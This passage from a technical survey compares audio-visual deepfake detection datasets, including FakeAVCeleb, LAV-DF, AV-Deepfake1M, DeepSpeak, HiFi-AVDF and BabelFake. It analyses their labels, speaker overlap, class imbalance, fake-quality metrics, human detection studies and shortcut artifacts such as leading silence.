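- **Delete:** removing "not" from "I'm not going to" reverses its meaning. The software removes the word from the soundtrack and leaves only background noise in its place.

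These descriptions apply when both tracks are fake. Both datasets also contain clips in which only the sound or only the picture is altered.

AV-Deepfake1M uses two voice generators. For 721 people, the researchers trained a separate VITS model on each voice, which took about three hours per person. For everyone else, they used YourTTS, which can imitate a voice without such training. They either generated the whole altered sentence and extracted the new word, or generated only the new word. A third generator, TalkLip, redrew the mouths. The test set contains only VITS speech, so test scores don't measure how well a detector handles YourTTS.

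The labels in both datasets record when each altered segment starts and ends and which track was altered. The timings make a large difference to training. Two small picture-only detectors, Meso4 and MesoInception4, had AUCs of about 0.50 on AV-Deepfake1M when trained with one label per video. With a label for every frame, their AUCs rose to 0.63 and 0.64. A single label marks the whole clip as fake when nearly all its frames are real, so most of what the detector learns from that clip is wrong.

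When Cai and colleagues insert a word only into the soundtrack of an AV-Deepfake1M clip, they generate extra frames with the mouth closed to fill the time. They still label the picture "real" because they inserted no word into it, so a picture-only detector that correctly notices the generated frames would be marked wrong. They also provide a version of the test set without fakes that alter only the sound, which is the better choice for testing such a detector.

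The amount of fake material is much smaller than the clip counts suggest. LAV-DF has 114,253 altered segments averaging 0.65 seconds each, or less than 21 hours in total. In a typical eight-second fake, more than 90% of the footage would be real.

Neither dataset has the captions, edits or off-screen narration found in social media videos, and neither includes face swaps, avatars or entirely fake speech. A detector trained only on them learns to find short alterations and may not recognise a video that is entirely fake. Cai and colleagues later added more generators and artificial damage in AV-Deepfake1M++, but it still consists mainly of word edits.

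### DeepSpeak: webcam recordings in three versions

Barrington and colleagues used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 500 US residents who were native English speakers aged 18 to 75, and paid them $7 each. The participants recorded themselves by webcam while reading sentences, answering questions and performing actions such as waving a hand in front of their face, leaning towards the camera, yawning and clapping.

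The action clips are useful for testing whether a detector still works when the face is covered or the head is turned. However, some contain no speech, so anyone testing a detector that compares lip movements with sound should score them separately.

DeepSpeak's fakes are face swaps, lip-syncs and avatars. Three commercial services (ElevenLabs, PlayAI and Speechify) cloned the voices. DeepSpeak has no clips that combine a real picture with a fake voice, whereas FakeAVCeleb has 500.

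The paper counts 14 video generators, but some are variants of the same program. For example, it counts INSwapper both on its own and with a second program that repairs badly drawn teeth and lips. Counting each underlying program once gives three for face swaps, four for lip-sync and three for avatars, or ten in total. The variants are still useful because forgers can also clean up their fakes, but a detector that recognises one variant may already have learned much of what it needs to recognise another.

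Barrington and colleagues have described three versions:

| Version | People | Real clips | Fake clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 220 | 6,226 | 6,799 | 44.3 |
| 1.1 | 220 | 6,667 | 6,796 | 48.0 |
| 2.0 | 280 | 9,376 | 7,209 | 52.7 |

DeepSpeak version 1.1 corrects minor errors in version 1.0 and shows the same 220 people. Version 2.0 has 280 new people and newer generators. The researchers recommend combining 1.1 and 2.0, which gives the 16,043 real and 14,005 fake clips in the main table. Adding version 1.0 as well would count most of its clips twice.

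The researchers converted the real recordings in version 1 to H.264 but left those in version 2.0 in their original encoding to preserve quality. In both versions, they converted the source videos to H.264 before making the fakes. Users should therefore check whether the real clips can be told from the fakes by their encoding.

DeepSpeak's labels apply to whole clips, and its makers say every video is either entirely real or entirely fake. They asked participants to sit in the middle of the frame in a well-lit room, keep background noise low and make sure nobody else was visible, and they removed recordings that broke these rules. The cameras, rooms and faces vary, but the dataset has none of the interruptions and competing sounds that are common in videos posted on social media.

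### Missing features are often a choice

DeepSpeak focuses mainly on people impersonating others on video calls, such as job applicants who pretend to be someone else. A caller normally appears alone, facing the camera, with no captions or cuts. Adding captions or cuts would have made the dataset less like these calls. One of its face-swap settings simulates a live camera feed. The hardware couldn't produce full-speed video in real time, so the fakes run at about 12 frames per second.

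Still, the researchers didn't send DeepSpeak's clips through a calling service. Participants recorded in their browsers at up to 8 Mbit/s, or about 0.29 bits per pixel at 1280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames per second. That is more than five times the figure for the illustrative platform copy in the section on compression. In Xue and colleagues' experiment, sending speech through calling services more than doubled a voice detector's average error rate. A good score on DeepSpeak is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a call with a poor connection.

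The two word-editing datasets need exact times for every alteration, which the researchers know because they made the fakes. Somebody collecting posted fakes would have to find the altered word by ear or compare the clip with an original, and could easily miss it. Making fakes in a laboratory is the practical way to get hundreds of thousands of precise labels. The labels would stay precise if the researchers added captions and cuts, as long as the software tracked how the edits moved each segment. Clips without these edits are suitable for an early test of whether a detector can find altered words at all, but they don't show whether it could do so in an edited post.

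FakeAVCeleb had a different aim, to provide all four combinations of real and fake video and audio. Short, clear clips made this easier because the generators work best on a visible, centred face. But Khalid and colleagues also described their dataset as realistic, so it is fair to point out how little of the video posted on social media it covers.

### VoxCeleb2 as a shared source

FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M all take their real clips from VoxCeleb2, which has more than a million clips of 6,112 celebrities. If a detector is trained on one of the three and tested on another, the same people, or even the same original clips, may therefore appear in both sets.

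If the researchers had chosen people at random, the expected number shared by two datasets would be

people in the first × people in the second / 6,112.

If the datasets had drawn people at random from VoxCeleb2's 6,112 celebrities, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M would share about 52 people (153 × 2,068 / 6,112), and FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M would share about 169. Each figure is about a third of the people in the smaller dataset. The choices weren't random, so the true numbers could be quite different, and a preference for English speakers would tend to increase the overlap. VoxCeleb2 gives every celebrity an identifier, so users can compare these before a test and remove anyone who appears in both datasets.

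Even if the three datasets share no people, they all consist of interview footage cropped around the speaker's face. A detector that relies on these properties could do well on all three and then fail on a wide shot filmed on a phone.

FakeAVCeleb and LAV-DF also share the generators SV2TTS and Wav2Lip. Training a detector on FakeAVCeleb and testing it on LAV-DF is a useful way to check whether it can go from whole-clip fakes to short alterations, but it doesn't test much of how the detector handles unfamiliar footage or generators. AV-Deepfake1M at least uses different generators.

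AV-Deepfake1M and LAV-DF both use footage from VoxCeleb2, which makes one result harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues found that Xception's AUC on LAV-DF rose from 0.84 to 0.90 when they trained it on AV-Deepfake1M before fine-tuning it on LAV-DF, instead of training it on LAV-DF alone. The model may have learned more general signs of forgery from the larger dataset, but some of the gain could also come from seeing more VoxCeleb2 footage, possibly including people in the LAV-DF test set. Repeating the experiment without the people who appear in both datasets would help separate these explanations.

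DeepSpeak is better suited to a cross-dataset test because it uses new recordings of different people. Version 1.1 still uses Wav2Lip, but version 2.0 shares no generators with the other three datasets. AV-Deepfake1M++ uses two of the lip-sync generators in version 2.0, Diff2Lip and LatentSync, so a detector trained on one of those two datasets would already have seen some of the generators in the other.

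### When always answering "fake" gives a good score

The first column below shows how accurate a program would be on each dataset if it labelled every sample "fake". The other columns show how much the researchers reused people and footage.

| Dataset | Accuracy of always answering "fake" | Clips per person | Real clips per person | Fakes per real clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 97.5% | 40 | 1 | 39 |
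| LAV-DF | 73.3% | 891 | 238 | 2.7 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 75.0% | 555 | 139 | 3.0 |
| DeepSpeak | 46.6% | 60 | 32 | 0.9 |

Suppose a detector correctly labels 95% of the fakes in FakeAVCeleb and 80% of the real clips. That is 18,525 fakes and 400 real clips, which gives an accuracy of 94.6%. Always answering "fake" would score higher, although the detector is clearly more useful.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on real clips and the accuracy on fakes:

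(0.80 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.875.

A detector that always answers "fake" gets a balanced accuracy of (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, however many fakes there are. Class balance doesn't affect AUC either, but it does affect average precision, another common score. A detector that scores clips at random would have an average precision of about 0.975 on FakeAVCeleb if "fake" is the positive class.

Accuracy can be misleading on AV-Deepfake1M because 75.0% of the test set is fake. When Cai and colleagues trained Meso4 and MesoInception4 with one label per video, both were 75.00% accurate, but their AUCs were about 0.50, so they could barely tell real from fake. Xception, trained with a label for every frame, had a much better AUC of 0.69, but its accuracy was only 61.33%.

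Researchers often avoid the imbalance in FakeAVCeleb by using only some of the fakes. *AV-Lip-Sync+*, for example, tests on 70 real and 70 fake clips. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, but each real clip changes the accuracy on real clips by 1.4 percentage points. If a detector correctly labels 63 of the 70 real clips (90%), the 95% margin of error is about seven points either way, so a difference of two or three points between detectors could easily be chance.

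*Zero-Shot Fake Video Detection by Audio-Visual Consistency* (2024) keeps far more fakes, with 50 real and 2,085 fake clips from 50 celebrities. The additional fakes show in more detail which ones the detector misses, but the false-alarm rate is no more precise because it still depends on only 50 real clips.

Another solution is to add real clips from VoxCeleb2, as *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* does for training. Khalid and colleagues suggest this themselves. This is easy and adds new people, but the extra clips should be selected and processed in the same way as the rest. For instance, if the added clips include people with glasses and the original dataset doesn't, a detector may learn that glasses mean "real".

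### Many fakes of one clip are not independent

If a detector wrongly flags a certain celebrity because of unusual lighting, it makes one mistake on a test set with one clip of that person and may make hundreds on a test set with 800 similarly lit clips. Researchers learn about only one problem in both cases, so the extra clips make the score look more precise than it is.

Fakes made from the same clip are especially similar. In the word-editing datasets, two fakes may have the same face, room and sentence and differ only in whether the researchers changed the sound, the picture or both, so a detector that misses one will often miss the other. In FakeAVCeleb, the face may change from one fake to the next, but the background and much of the movement stay the same.

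Counting frames overstates the variety in a dataset even more than counting videos does, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Khalid, Kim and colleagues trained their image detectors on 133,724 frames, but these came from 720 videos, an average of 186 frames per video.

Statisticians use a formula to estimate how many independent samples a repetitive collection is worth:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

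Here n is the number of clips, m is the number of clips per person, and ρ (rho) measures how similar a detector's results are for clips of the same person. The value of ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results for different people, and 1 if every clip of a person gives the same result. The table uses 0.05 as an illustration.

| Test set | Clips | People | Clips per person | Effective sample size |
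|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV-DF | 26,100 | 31 | 842 | About 600 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 343,240 | 411 | 835 | About 8,000 |
| DeepSpeak | 6,192 | About 100 | 62 | About 1,500 |

With ρ = 0.05, the DeepSpeak test set has more than twice the effective size of the LAV-DF test set, although it has less than a quarter as many clips. Adding more fakes of the same people would hardly increase the effective size, which for LAV-DF could never exceed 31 / 0.05 = 620. These numbers are only a rough guide because ρ depends on the detector and the formula ignores the extra similarity between fakes of the same clip.

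Repeating the same people is less of a problem in training. Real and fake clips of the same person can teach a detector to ignore who is speaking, and hundreds of clips of one person can show a generator's mistakes on many different words. But they can't show how the generator behaves on other faces, so a developer who has enough clips of each person will probably gain more from adding people.

Having the same people in more than one set can also distort the validation score. LAV-DF avoids this by using different people in its training, validation and test sets. AV-Deepfake1M has 411 separate people in its test set, but its validation clips were taken at random from the training data, so the same people appear in training and validation. The validation score may therefore be too high and mislead a developer who uses it to decide when to stop training. Holding back some of the 1,657 training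 people for validation would fix this.

A margin of error should also account for the same people appearing in multiple clips. One way to calculate it is to draw a random sample of people from the test set, allowing repeats, and include all of a person's clips each time that person is drawn. The middle 95% of the scores from a thousand such samples gives the margin. For face swaps, which involve two people, it is safer to treat everyone connected by a swap as one group. Drawing individual clips instead of people would give a much narrower margin, especially on LAV-DF, where the test depends on 31 people.

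## Comparing how good the fakes are

A dataset can include hundreds of people and still contain unconvincing fakes. Researchers who call their fakes high-quality usually cite a few scores as evidence. Some scores measure how closely a fake matches its source footage, and others measure how many viewers it convinces. A fake can do well on both and still be easy for a detector to identify.

### How researchers score a fake

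PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a fake frame with the real frame behind it, pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. At a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels (dB), a typical pixel is off by about 8 levels, and at 40 dB by about 2.5.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches of the two frames instead. For a real patch x and a fake patch y,

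SSIM = (2μ<sub>x</sub>μ<sub>y</sub> + c₁)(2σ<sub>xy</sub> + c₂) / [(μ<sub>x</sub>² + μ<sub>y</sub>² + c₁)(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² + c₂)],

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σ<sub>xy</sub> shows how far the two patches vary together, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and a lower score means they are more alike.

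All three measures give better scores to fakes that change less of the original video. A generator that returned the video untouched would get a perfect score, and face swaps are at a disadvantage because they have to change more of the picture than lip-sync fakes do. The measures also score each frame separately, so they miss flicker and lips that don't match the sound.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares a set of fake frames with a set of real ones. A neural network turns each frame into a list of features, and FID then compares the averages and the spread of the two sets:

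FID = ‖m<sub>r</sub> − m<sub>f</sub>‖² + trace(C<sub>r</sub> + C<sub>f</sub> − 2(C<sub>r</sub>C<sub>f</sub>)<sup>½</sup>).

Here m is the average feature list of the real (r) or fake (f) frames, and C describes how the features vary together. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Small samples push FID up. FAD applies the same idea to sound.

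Lip-sync scores come from SyncNet, a network that turns a short stretch of mouth movement and a short stretch of sound into two lists of numbers. The lists are close together if the movement and sound match. Software shifts the sound relative to the picture and measures the distance between the lists at each offset. The lip-sync distance is the smallest of these distances, and the lip-sync confidence is the median distance minus the smallest. A good match has a low distance and a high confidence. Segna and colleagues note that the generator LatentSync was trained using SyncNet's feedback. Its fakes may therefore score well partly because of that training.

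Speaker similarity works much the same way for voices. A network summarises the fake voice and a real recording of the person as two vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them, which ranges from −1 to 1. It shows whether the voice sounds like the right person, but not whether the intonation is natural.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the fakes, usually from 1 to 5, and average the ratings into an opinion score. Or they can ask viewers whether each clip is real or fake. This test has to include real clips, because somebody who trusts every video would be fooled by every fake.

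| Measure | What it needs | What must match for a fair comparison between datasets |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | The matching real frame | Type of fake and share of frames altered |
| FID, FAD | A set of real clips, which can show other people | Sample size, cropping and kind of reference footage |
| Lip-sync distance and confidence | Only the fake | Frame rate and face cropping |
| Speaker similarity | A real recording of the same person | Voice network and share of speech that is fake |
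| Opinion score | Only the fake | Raters, question and rating scale |
| How often people spot the fake | Some real clips | Viewers, clip length and mix of real and fake |

### Scores for FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M

Khalid and colleagues describe FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync as accurate. The scores below come from Cai and colleagues, who measured FakeAVCeleb and LAV-DF alongside their own AV-Deepfake1M. Their picture scores cover only fakes with an altered picture, and their sound scores cover only fakes with altered sound.

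| Measure | Better if | FakeAVCeleb | LAV-DF | AV-Deepfake1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (dB) | Higher | 29.82 | 33.06 | 39.49 |
| SSIM | Higher | 0.919 | 0.898 | 0.977 |
| FID | Lower | 2.29 | 1.92 | 0.49 |
| Speaker similarity | Higher | 0.543 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio of the sound (dB) | Higher | 2.16 | 7.83 | 9.39 |
| FAD | Lower | 6.598 | 0.306 | 0.088 |

AV-Deepfake1M is best on every row, but the table needs to be read with care, as the speaker-similarity row shows. FakeAVCeleb scores 0.543 and LAV-DF scores 0.984, even though both use the same voice cloner, SV2TTS. This is probably because FakeAVCeleb replaces the whole soundtrack while LAV-DF replaces only a word or two, so most of the speech in a LAV-DF clip is the real person's.

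The same problem could affect the picture scores. If the squared error is averaged over the whole clip and the unaltered frames match the original, altering a tenth of the frames instead of all of them adds 10 dB to the PSNR, which is close to the 9.7 dB gap between FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M. FakeAVCeleb's face swaps also change more of each frame than redrawing a mouth does.

LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M are easier to compare because both change a few words in VoxCeleb2 interviews. But the altered segments take up a smaller share of the average AV-Deepfake1M clip, which may explain part of its lead.

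The measures don't always give the same ranking. LAV-DF has a better PSNR than FakeAVCeleb but a worse SSIM. Cai and colleagues also scored FaceForensics++. Its PSNR of 24.40 was lower than that of all three datasets in the table, but its FID of 1.06 was better than FakeAVCeleb's and LAV-DF's. Signal-to-noise ratio measures only how clean the speech is, so a perfect voice clone recorded over café noise would score badly.

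### How often viewers notice an altered word

Cai and colleagues also ran a user study with 25 people who had experience of video manipulation in computer vision. Each person judged five real and five fake clips from each of two datasets, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M. Each fake had one altered segment. Participants were right 84.0% of the time on LAV-DF and 68.6% on AV-Deepfake1M, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

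With at most 250 judgments per dataset, each accuracy has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants also marked where they thought the alteration was, but even specialists who suspected a fake could rarely identify the altered word. Under the 50% overlap rule from the AV-Deepfake1M++ tests, participants' average precision was 14.2% on LAV-DF and 1.9% on AV-Deepfake1M.

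Members of the public do worse. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) showed 48 AV-Deepfake1M clips to 120 workers on Prolific, nearly all of them in the US. Twelve clips were real, 12 had only the sound altered, 12 had only the picture altered and 12 had both altered. Each worker judged four clips, and each clip got ten judgments.

Workers called the fakes real in 54.7% of judgments and called the real clips fake in 22.5%, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 61%. They missed 45.0% of the sound-only fakes and 60.8% of those with both sound and video altered, so redrawing the mouth to match the new word seems to make the fake harder to spot.

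Taking a majority vote increased the share of fakes that were missed. The majority judged 26 of the 36 fakes (72%) to be real, but wrongly flagged only one of the 12 real clips. Voting cancels out individual errors only when most people are right about a clip.

Clip length probably matters too. Soprano and colleagues repeated the experiment with clips from the Trusted Media Challenge dataset, and workers missed 36.7% of the fakes, with the same rate of false alarms. Those clips had a median length of 56 seconds, against 7 seconds for AV-Deepfake1M. The fakes also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of length. But a viewer has little chance to notice one wrong word in a seven-second clip of a stranger, so results from such clips may understate how often people would notice a longer fake on social media.

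### DeepSpeak's look-alike pairs

The makers of DeepSpeak tried to improve their face swaps before running any generator, by pairing people who already looked alike. Barrington and colleagues used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The matching works as follows:

1. Take five random frames of each person, leaving out poor ones.
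2. Compute a CLIP embedding for each frame and average the five.
3. Compare people by the cosine distance between their averages.
4. Group the closest people into pairs with a clustering program that limits the size of each group.

Barrington and colleagues also tried ArcFace, a face-recognition network and the more obvious choice, but found by eye that CLIP gave better matches for women and people of colour. The measured difference was small. The paired faces had an FID of 214 with CLIP and 222 with ArcFace, and LPIPS scores of 0.61 and 0.65 respectively.

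The paper then gives averages for DeepSpeak as a whole and for three older datasets, including DF40, a collection of fakes made with 40 methods.

| Dataset | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeak | 238 | 0.46 |
| FaceForensics | 317 | 0.74 |
| DF40 | 325 | 0.68 |
| DFDC | 408 | 0.70 |

Barrington and colleagues describe DeepSpeak's FID as 36% better than DF40's, but that percentage is relative to DeepSpeak's own score. Relative to DF40's score, DeepSpeak's FID is 27% lower.

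These figures probably reflect likeness more than realism. The comparison between CLIP and ArcFace applied the same two measures to pairs of real faces, where a lower score meant only that the two people looked more alike. The paper doesn't specify which images the 238 compares. If it compares the two people in each pair, it measures how closely they were matched and not how well the generators worked. If it compares fakes with their source footage, a good match still lowers it, because swapping in a similar face changes less of the picture. In both cases, a poor swap between people who look alike could score better than a convincing swap between people who don't.

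The mix of fakes also affects the comparison. DeepSpeak's average covers all its videos, including lip-sync fakes that keep the person's own face, whereas the paper lists only face swaps for DFDC. The score of 238 can't be compared with the FIDs of 0.49 to 2.29 that Cai and colleagues report, because numbers that far apart must have been calculated differently.

Matching is still sensible, and Barrington and colleagues point out that forgers also choose actors who resemble their target. Researchers could test how much matching helps by making swaps of matched and random pairs with the same generator and showing both to viewers. The paper's main text reports no user study, so its scores are weak evidence that DeepSpeak's fakes would convince more people than DF40's.

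### Omni-Fake: a million samples, few of them talking heads

Omni-Fake, released in May 2026, has 1,137,000 samples in its main set, but 792,000 of them are images. Only 15,000 are talking-head videos with sound, half of them real and half fake. A second set, for testing on unfamiliar generators, has 209,000 samples, including 8,000 talking-head videos. The two sets together have 23,000 talking-head videos, so Omni-Fake is only slightly larger than FakeAVCeleb for audio-visual work.

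The *Omni-Fake* paper gives opinion scores and the accuracy of people who judged whether samples were real or fake.

| Type of sample | Opinion score, main set | Human accuracy, main set | Opinion score, second set | Human accuracy, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.18 | 79% | 3.93 | 72% |
| Video | 4.11 | 83% | 3.97 | 91% |
| Audio | 4.27 | 62% | 4.18 | 58% |
| Talking heads | 3.74 | 94% | 3.27 | 89% |

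People spotted the talking heads far more often than the audio. A developer who wants fakes that deceive viewers should be wary of the talking-head part, even though the paper describes the dataset as high-quality. The paper doesn't report who the judges were, how many clips they saw or what share of the clips was fake. Two thirds of the audio samples in the main set are partly or wholly fake, so if the test had the same mix, always answering "fake" would have been 67% accurate, which is higher than the human judges' accuracy.

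The talking heads in the second set got lower ratings than those in the main set, but people caught them less often. Ratings and verdicts evidently measure different things, since viewers can dislike a blurry clip without thinking it is fake. The second set includes fakes from DeepSpeak 2.0, so its 89% is the closest figure in this comparison to a human result for DeepSpeak, but it also covers other generators, with no breakdown by generator.

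The talking heads in Omni-Fake's main set have a lip-sync confidence of 7.7 and a distance of 8.6. The paper gives no scores for the real clips, so readers can't tell whether the fakes are synced as well as the real clips.

Detectors also did better on talking heads than on audio, but by a much smaller margin than people did. After training on the main set, the best existing detector was 88% accurate on talking heads, compared with 94% for people. On audio, the best existing detector was 82% accurate, compared with 62% for people, even though the detector had the harder task of separating real, partly fake and wholly fake recordings.

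### Older and newer generators

The fakes in older datasets were also made differently from current ones. The table gives the year of each generator, mostly from *Leave No Stone Unturned* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and from Segna and colleagues.

| Dataset | Picture | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | Faceswap (2017), FSGAN (2019), Wav2Lip (2020) | SV2TTS (2018) |
| LAV-DF | Wav2Lip (2020) | SV2TTS (2018) |
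| AV-Deepfake1M | TalkLip (2023) | VITS (2021), YourTTS (2022) |
| DeepSpeak | Open-source programs up to 2025 | ElevenLabs, PlayAI, Speechify |
| HiFi-AVDF | Veo 3.1, Sora 2, Kling 2.5, WAN 2.5, Seedance 1.0, PixVerse V5 (all 2025) | Mostly the same services |
| BabelFake | HiFiFace (2021), InSwapper and LatentSync (2024), eight others from 2025 and 2026 | ChatterBox (2025), Qwen3-TTS, FishAudio2 and OmniVoice (2026) |

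The fakes in FakeAVCeleb, LAV-DF and AV-Deepfake1M were all made by editing part of an existing video. The commercial services used for HiFi-AVDF generate the whole frame, so a detector that relies on finding a seam between a new face and the original head won't find one.

HiFi-AVDF contains 1,905 real YouTube clips and one fake for each. Sora 2 got only a written description of the real clip, four other services got the description and one frame, and Seedance got one frame and the original soundtrack. The clips last 4 to 10 seconds. Experts wrote the prompts and kept the fakes that looked most convincing, but the paper reports no quality scores and no user study, so "high-fidelity" rests on the experts' judgment. Peng and colleagues also rejected real clips with poor pictures or obvious background noise, which removes much of what makes posted video difficult.

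Detectors do badly on HiFi-AVDF. Peng and colleagues trained eight detectors on older data such as FakeAVCeleb, and the average AUC on HiFi-AVDF ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Their own detector was the best of the eight, and it had an AUC above 0.99 on FakeAVCeleb and 0.99 on KoDF, a Korean dataset it had not trained on.

Peng and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic and better synchronised fakes. That may be right, but the new generators were also unfamiliar to the detectors, whereas three of KoDF's six generators are also in FakeAVCeleb. Because quality and familiarity changed together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

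BabelFake is much larger, with 20,117 real and 379,582 fake clips of 496 people, totalling 1,324 hours. Segna and colleagues used four face-swap programs, three lip-sync programs and four that animate a portrait, and combined some of them with four voice cloners. They tested the fakes on both people and machines.

### Why a convincing fake can be easy for a machine

In that test, 51 fluent speakers rated 1,036 BabelFake clips as real, probably real, probably fake or fake. They rated 87.6% of the real clips as real or probably real. The table shows how often they gave fakes either of those two ratings, next to the average AUC of audio-visual detectors that had not been trained on BabelFake.

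| Generator | Soundtrack | Clips rated | Fooled viewers | Detectors' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentSync (lip-sync) | Real | 30 | 66.7% | 0.59 |
| LatentSync (lip-sync) | Cloned | 78 | 26.9% | 0.73 |
| KeySync (lip-sync) | Real | 30 | 63.3% | 0.53 |
| KeySync (lip-sync) | Cloned | 113 | 38.1% | 0.62 |
| CanonSwap (face swap) | Real | 18 | 50.0% | 0.77 |
| AvatarForcing (portrait) | Cloned | 118 | 48.3% | 0.79 |
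| UniAVGen (portrait) | Real | 72 | 26.4% | 0.62 |
| PersonaLive (portrait) | Cloned | 111 | 7.2% | 0.81 |

UniAVGen's fakes fooled about a quarter of viewers, yet detectors could barely tell them from real clips. AvatarForcing's fakes fooled viewers almost twice as often, but detectors caught them much more easily. CanonSwap's fakes show the same pattern as AvatarForcing's, but the evidence is weaker because the 50% rate at which they fooled viewers comes from only 18 clips and has a margin of error of more than 20 points.

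People and detectors find some of the same fakes easy or hard to spot. PersonaLive fakes were easy for both, and keeping the real soundtrack made LatentSync and KeySync fakes harder for both. Segna and colleagues found a correlation of −0.48 between the share of viewers fooled and the detectors' AUC, so a linear relationship with one would account for about 23% of the variation in the other.

One figure in their results for LatentSync with real sound must be wrong. They report an average rating of 3.17 on a scale where 4 means fake, but they also report that 66.7% of the ratings were 1 or 2, which would make the average at most 2.67. The average is probably the mistake, because the 66.7% fits the total for LatentSync.

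A viewer may notice stiff expressions or a strange gaze that a detector comparing only lips with speech would miss. Detectors can also pick up faint, regular pixel patterns that no viewer would see. Heavy compression removes many of those patterns, so a worse-looking copy can be harder to detect, as the LipSyncTIMIT results showed.

How generators rank from easy to hard to detect also depends on the detector. In the HiFi-AVDF tests by Peng and colleagues, the detector AVFF had an AUC of 0.78 on Kling and 0.50 on Sora 2, while another, PIA, had 0.73 on both. AVH-Align, which checks whether sound and picture match, had its highest AUC, 0.76, on PixVerse and only 0.49 on Seedance.

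A detector's training data affects its score even more. When Segna and colleagues tested versions of AVH-Align trained on other datasets, the AUC on BabelFake was at most 0.71. After training on BabelFake, AVH-Align reached 0.97 on people who weren't in the training data, with fakes from the same generators it was trained on. The fakes were as convincing as before, so the higher score came from the training.

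## Checking whether accidental clues give away the label

A detector whose score jumps after training on a dataset may have learned to recognise a generator's mistakes. It may also have learned a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in that dataset but has nothing to do with whether the content is fake. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) gives an example from image recognition. In the Pascal VOC 2007 collection, every picture of a horse had a particular watermark, so a program could find the horses without learning what a horse looks like.

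### How a shortcut gets into a dataset

Laboratory datasets pick up accidental clues to the label when researchers process real and fake clips differently. Researchers may copy the real clips unchanged from the source collection. To make a fake, they decode the source clip, run the generator, join the new video to a soundtrack and save the result with whatever settings their software uses. These steps may change the volume, the frame rate or the exact moment the sound starts, even though none of these changes is part of the forgery.

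Training adjusts a network in whatever way reduces its errors, and a small difference present in every fake is easier to learn than flaws around the mouth that vary from clip to clip. The same software produced the held-back test clips, so this shortcut also works on them and the test score is misleadingly high.

An accidental clue may be missing from posted video, because platforms transcode real and fake uploads alike, and an editor may have cut the opening second or laid music over it. A detector that relied on the clue may have learned little else. It can also raise false alarms, because genuine posts sometimes contain the clue by chance. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes this risk for speech rebuilt by a neural codec, a compression program based on a neural network. Detectors trained on such speech as "fake" associate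 codec traces with fakes, and may flag genuine speech that somebody has compressed with such a codec.

### Silence at the start of the soundtrack

Fakes in FakeAVCeleb begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence that the real clips lack. This is shorter than one frame of video at 25 frames per second, so viewers wouldn't notice it. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024) discovered the silence and found it in AV-Deepfake1M too, as they report in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*. They then built a classifier that used only the silence. The table shows its AUC before and after they trimmed the silence.

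| Dataset | Silence left in | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| FakeAVCeleb | 0.984 | 0.548 |
| AV-Deepfake1M | 0.982 | 0.506 |

On AV-Deepfake1M's official test set, the silence alone gave an AUC of 0.984, compared with 0.69 for Xception.

The silence seems to come from the way the researchers saved the files, although nobody has established the cause. The altered words are usually some way into the clip, so they probably aren't the source. An AUC of 0.984 would also be unlikely if a large group of fakes lacked the silence, so even the fakes that alter only the picture probably have it.

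Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach (2025), in *DeepFake Doctor*, checked each type of fake in FakeAVCeleb separately and found the silence in every type with a cloned voice. But 9,000 of the 19,500 fakes keep their real soundtrack. If those lack the silence, a detector relying on it alone could reach an AUC of at most about 0.77 over the whole dataset. The 0.984 figure therefore probably applies to clips in which both tracks are fake, where Smeu and colleagues reported the clue.

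Audio researchers had already found a similar problem, with the opposite pattern, in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used collection of real and synthetic speech. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median of 0.77 seconds of silence before real speech and 0.05 seconds before fake speech. A detector that had learned from ASVspoof to treat leading silence as a sign of real speech would therefore mislabel clips in FakeAVCeleb.

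Elabid and Arar also tested whether the clue works on recordings from online platforms. Their silence-only classifier had an equal error rate of 18.8% or 23.4% on ASVspoof, depending on how quiet a sound had to be to count as silence. On the scraped collection In-the-Wild, the rate was between 49% and 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

They then trained small classifiers on features from WavLM, a general-purpose speech network, with and without silence at the ends of the recordings. The table shows the equal error rates for one of the 24 versions they tested.

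| Training speech | ASVspoof, untrimmed | ASVspoof, trimmed | In-the-Wild, untrimmed | In-the-Wild, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrimmed | 1.5% | 7.8% | 18.3% | 17.6% |
| Trimmed | 5.4% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 15.1% |

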